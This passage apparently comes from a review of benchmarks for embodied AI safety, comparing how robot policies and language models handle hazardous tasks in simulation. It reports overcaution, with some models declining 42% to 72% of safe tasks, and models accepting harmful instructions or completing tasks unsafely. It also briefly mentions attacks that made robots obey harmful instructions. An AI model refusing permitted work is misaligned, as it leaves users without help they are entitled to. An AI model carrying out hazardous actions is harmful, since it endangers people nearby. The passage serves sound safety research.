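ForesightSafety-VLA tests how a robot moves during tasks such as lifting a pot. Lyu and colleagues built 66 scenarios by adding hazards, narrowing the space the robot may move in, or requiring steps in a certain order. They used only objects already in RoboTwin, so the benchmark leaves out hazards that those objects can't represent.

The benchmark monitors contact force, distance from hot or electrified areas, clearance from obstacles and edges, the distance between the robot's two arms, and the order of its actions. Each measurement becomes a safety margin. For heat, this is

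margin = distance from the hot area − minimum safe distance

A negative margin is a violation. A small positive margin is a warning and adds to a running penalty, with smaller margins adding more. If the minimum distance is 5 centimeters and warnings begin at 10, an arm 12 centimeters away is safe, one at 7 gets a warning, and one at 3 is in violation. In one attempt, the robot lifted the pot but spent 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone.

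The table shows the results for OpenVLA-OFT and three other policies, including ACT, which learns by copying demonstrations.

| Policy | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

Changes to the layout or the camera images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did. LIBERO-Plus had shown a similar pattern on a different simulation engine and robot arm. The agreement is encouraging, though LIBERO-Plus measured task success rather than safety.

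The benchmark covers more physical hazards than SafeAgentBench, but often indirectly. It represents heat by distance, so it can't distinguish a warm plate from a burner hot enough to cause serious injury. It also uses substitute measures for spills. Contact errors like the RoboTwin 2.0 error described earlier could also distort its force readings.

The "Collaborative" category concerns the robot's own two arms, not a person working beside it. Lyu and colleagues leave interaction with people and tests on real robots for future work, so a good score doesn't show that a policy would avoid hitting someone.

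### Do models accept hazardous tasks?

Early results suggested that nearly all models would carry out dangerous instructions. Newer results depend much more on the model.

| Test | Model | Hazardous tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench, direct instructions | GPT-4, most cautious design | 10% |
| AGENTSAFE, harm to surroundings | GPT-4o | 12% |
| AGENTSAFE, harm to people | GPT-4o | 85% |
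| EmbodiSafety, sequences of frames | GPT-6 Astra | 68% |
| EmbodiSafety, sequences of frames | Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% |
| EmbodiSafety, sequences of frames | RoboBrain2.0-7B | 8% |

EmbodiSafety gives the model six possible responses, including asking a question, taking precautions and calling for human help, so a model that doesn't refuse a task hasn't necessarily gone ahead with it. Claude Opus 5.5 never simply proceeded with a harmful task, GPT-6 Astra did so in about 1% of cases, and RoboBrain2.0-7B, an open model designed for robots, did so in 84%. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that models in general accept hazardous tasks, although several open models still often do.

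The rise in refusals since 2024 is hard to measure from these tests. Yin and colleagues gave their agents no safety hints, while Cui and colleagues included refusal among the listed responses, which may make models more likely to choose it. The tasks also differ, which can greatly affect refusal rates. In AGENTSAFE, one model refused seven times as often when the instruction threatened people as when it threatened their surroundings.

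More caution also has a downside, since Claude Opus 5.5 failed to proceed with 42% of the safe tasks in the same sequences.

According to Li and colleagues, deliberate attacks have made three language-controlled systems follow harmful instructions: a self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot and a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Apart from those attacks, the evidence in the table comes from one simulator, AI2-THOR, and one collection of generated images. That evidence covers more than a dozen named model families, some of which may share pretrained components. The finding has therefore been tested much more broadly across models than across platforms.

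### Do models notice hazards and still act unsafely?

AGENTSAFE's perception scores of 95% to 100% only measure whether a model identified the objects in the room. A model can recognize a fork and a microwave without realizing that it is dangerous to put the fork in the microwave. Yet AGENTSAFE is often cited as evidence that models recognize a hazard but fail to plan around it, including by Li and colleagues and in the review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

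EmbodiSafety tests the claim more directly. It checks whether a model chooses the right type of response, then whether it identifies the risk, and finally whether its next step would deal with that risk. Some sequences show tasks that are acceptable only with precautions. On these, when a model passed the first two checks, its proposed step was still inadequate 20% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The leading closed models mainly had trouble making permitted tasks safe, since they failed the last check at most 2% of the time after correctly refusing a harmful task.

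These are written proposals that no robot carried out. GPT-5 judged them, and a related model, GPT-5.6, helped create the scenarios, so the benchmark could favor OpenAI's models. Any such bias seems small. Using a Claude or Gemini model as the judge instead changed the overall scores of five models by at most 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed in first place.

SAFERELBENCH adds some evidence from a simulator. Yang and colleagues gave models specific safety advice before tasks in which moving one object could make another fall. The advice helped some models but not others, so a lack of relevant information can't explain all the failures. It also sometimes reduced task completion.

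The finding therefore rests on one direct test with generated images and a partial test in BEHAVIOR-1K. Together they cover about nine named model families, and neither used a physical robot. Their measurements aren't comparable, because EmbodiSafety scores a proposed step while SAFERELBENCH scores a sequence of simulated actions.

### Does higher task success bring safety?

The finding that many successful attempts were unsafe has the widest support. It appeared in four groups of tests, each in a different simulator. Each row gives the range across policies or models.

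| Test | Simulator | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench, kitchen tasks | RoboCasa365 | Excessive contact, disturbed objects and other violations | 38–56% |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | RoboTwin | Force, heat, clearance, arm spacing or order of actions | 13–38% |
| SAFERELBENCH, tasks with spatial risks | BEHAVIOR-1K | A required precaution is missing or late | 44–69% |
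| Pham and colleagues' navigation tests | Habitat | Any contact with an obstacle | 39–57% |

The percentages can't show which robots or tasks are safer, because a light brush against a wall in Habitat counts as much as excessive force in RoboTwin. Even the two main figures from *SafeVLA-Bench* aren't directly comparable, because the 18–28% for LIBERO is a share of all attempts, while the 38–56% for RoboCasa365 is a share of successful attempts.

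Peng and colleagues' tests on a real Franka arm provide some confirmation. If they counted at most one violation per attempt, their totals for the changed Clutter task imply that at least 12 of the arm's 49 successes were unsafe.

The gap between success and safety has appeared in at least four simulators and on one real arm. The tests covered single-arm, two-arm and virtual navigation robots, and more than a dozen policies or model families, so no single simulation engine or pretrained model probably explains the whole gap. Its size is uncertain because every team defined safety differently.

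The stronger claim that more capable systems are no safer has much less support. In ForesightSafety-VLA, the policy with the most successes also had the smallest share of successes that were unsafe. SAFERELBENCH shows a similar pattern, with a correlation of about 0.8 across its seven models between the success rate and the share of successes that were safe. Systems that perceive and plan better may avoid some accidents even without special safety training.

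Making a model more cautious can reduce its usefulness. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on examples of safe responses. After training, neither model accepted a harmful task when tested on sequences of frames, but both failed to proceed with 72% of the safe tasks. The *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports a similar trade-off in IS-Bench, a set of 161 household scenarios, where asking models to reason about safety made them safer but less able to finish tasks.

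### The case for testing hazards in simulation

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bits to atoms* that safety scores from simulation may not transfer to real robots. Simulators often assume accurate sensors, constant delays and simplified contact. On a real robot, a sensor can lose its calibration and alter the collision rate, a delay can slow the response to danger, and worn parts can change the force of an impact. A simulator can also restore a broken cup at the start of the next attempt. Counting this reset as a recovery would make a robot seem better at recovering from its mistakes than it is.

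The main argument for testing in simulation is that many hazards are too dangerous to stage. Cui and colleagues point out that such events are also rare in recordings of real robots, so researchers can't simply collect enough examples. Feng and colleagues agree that simulation allows repeated tests at low risk. A lab can simulate a person reaching towards a moving robot arm thousands of times, but it can't ethically expose a volunteer to the same danger.

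When a lab can't stage a hazard physically, it has a strong reason to use simulation, but not to rely on one simulator. It can also test the hazard with a different engine, and the disagreements between driving simulators show why this is useful. Generated images offer a wider choice of dangerous scenes, but they can't be used to measure contact forces or to see what would happen after the robot followed a model's advice.

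Many hazards also have safe physical substitutes, like the tableware in Peng and colleagues' tests. A lab could measure contact force with a sensor in place of a person's hand, mark a cold area as hot, or check for spills with water and a tray. These tests could show whether a real robot also makes the movements that would cause an injury, though they wouldn't reproduce the injury itself.
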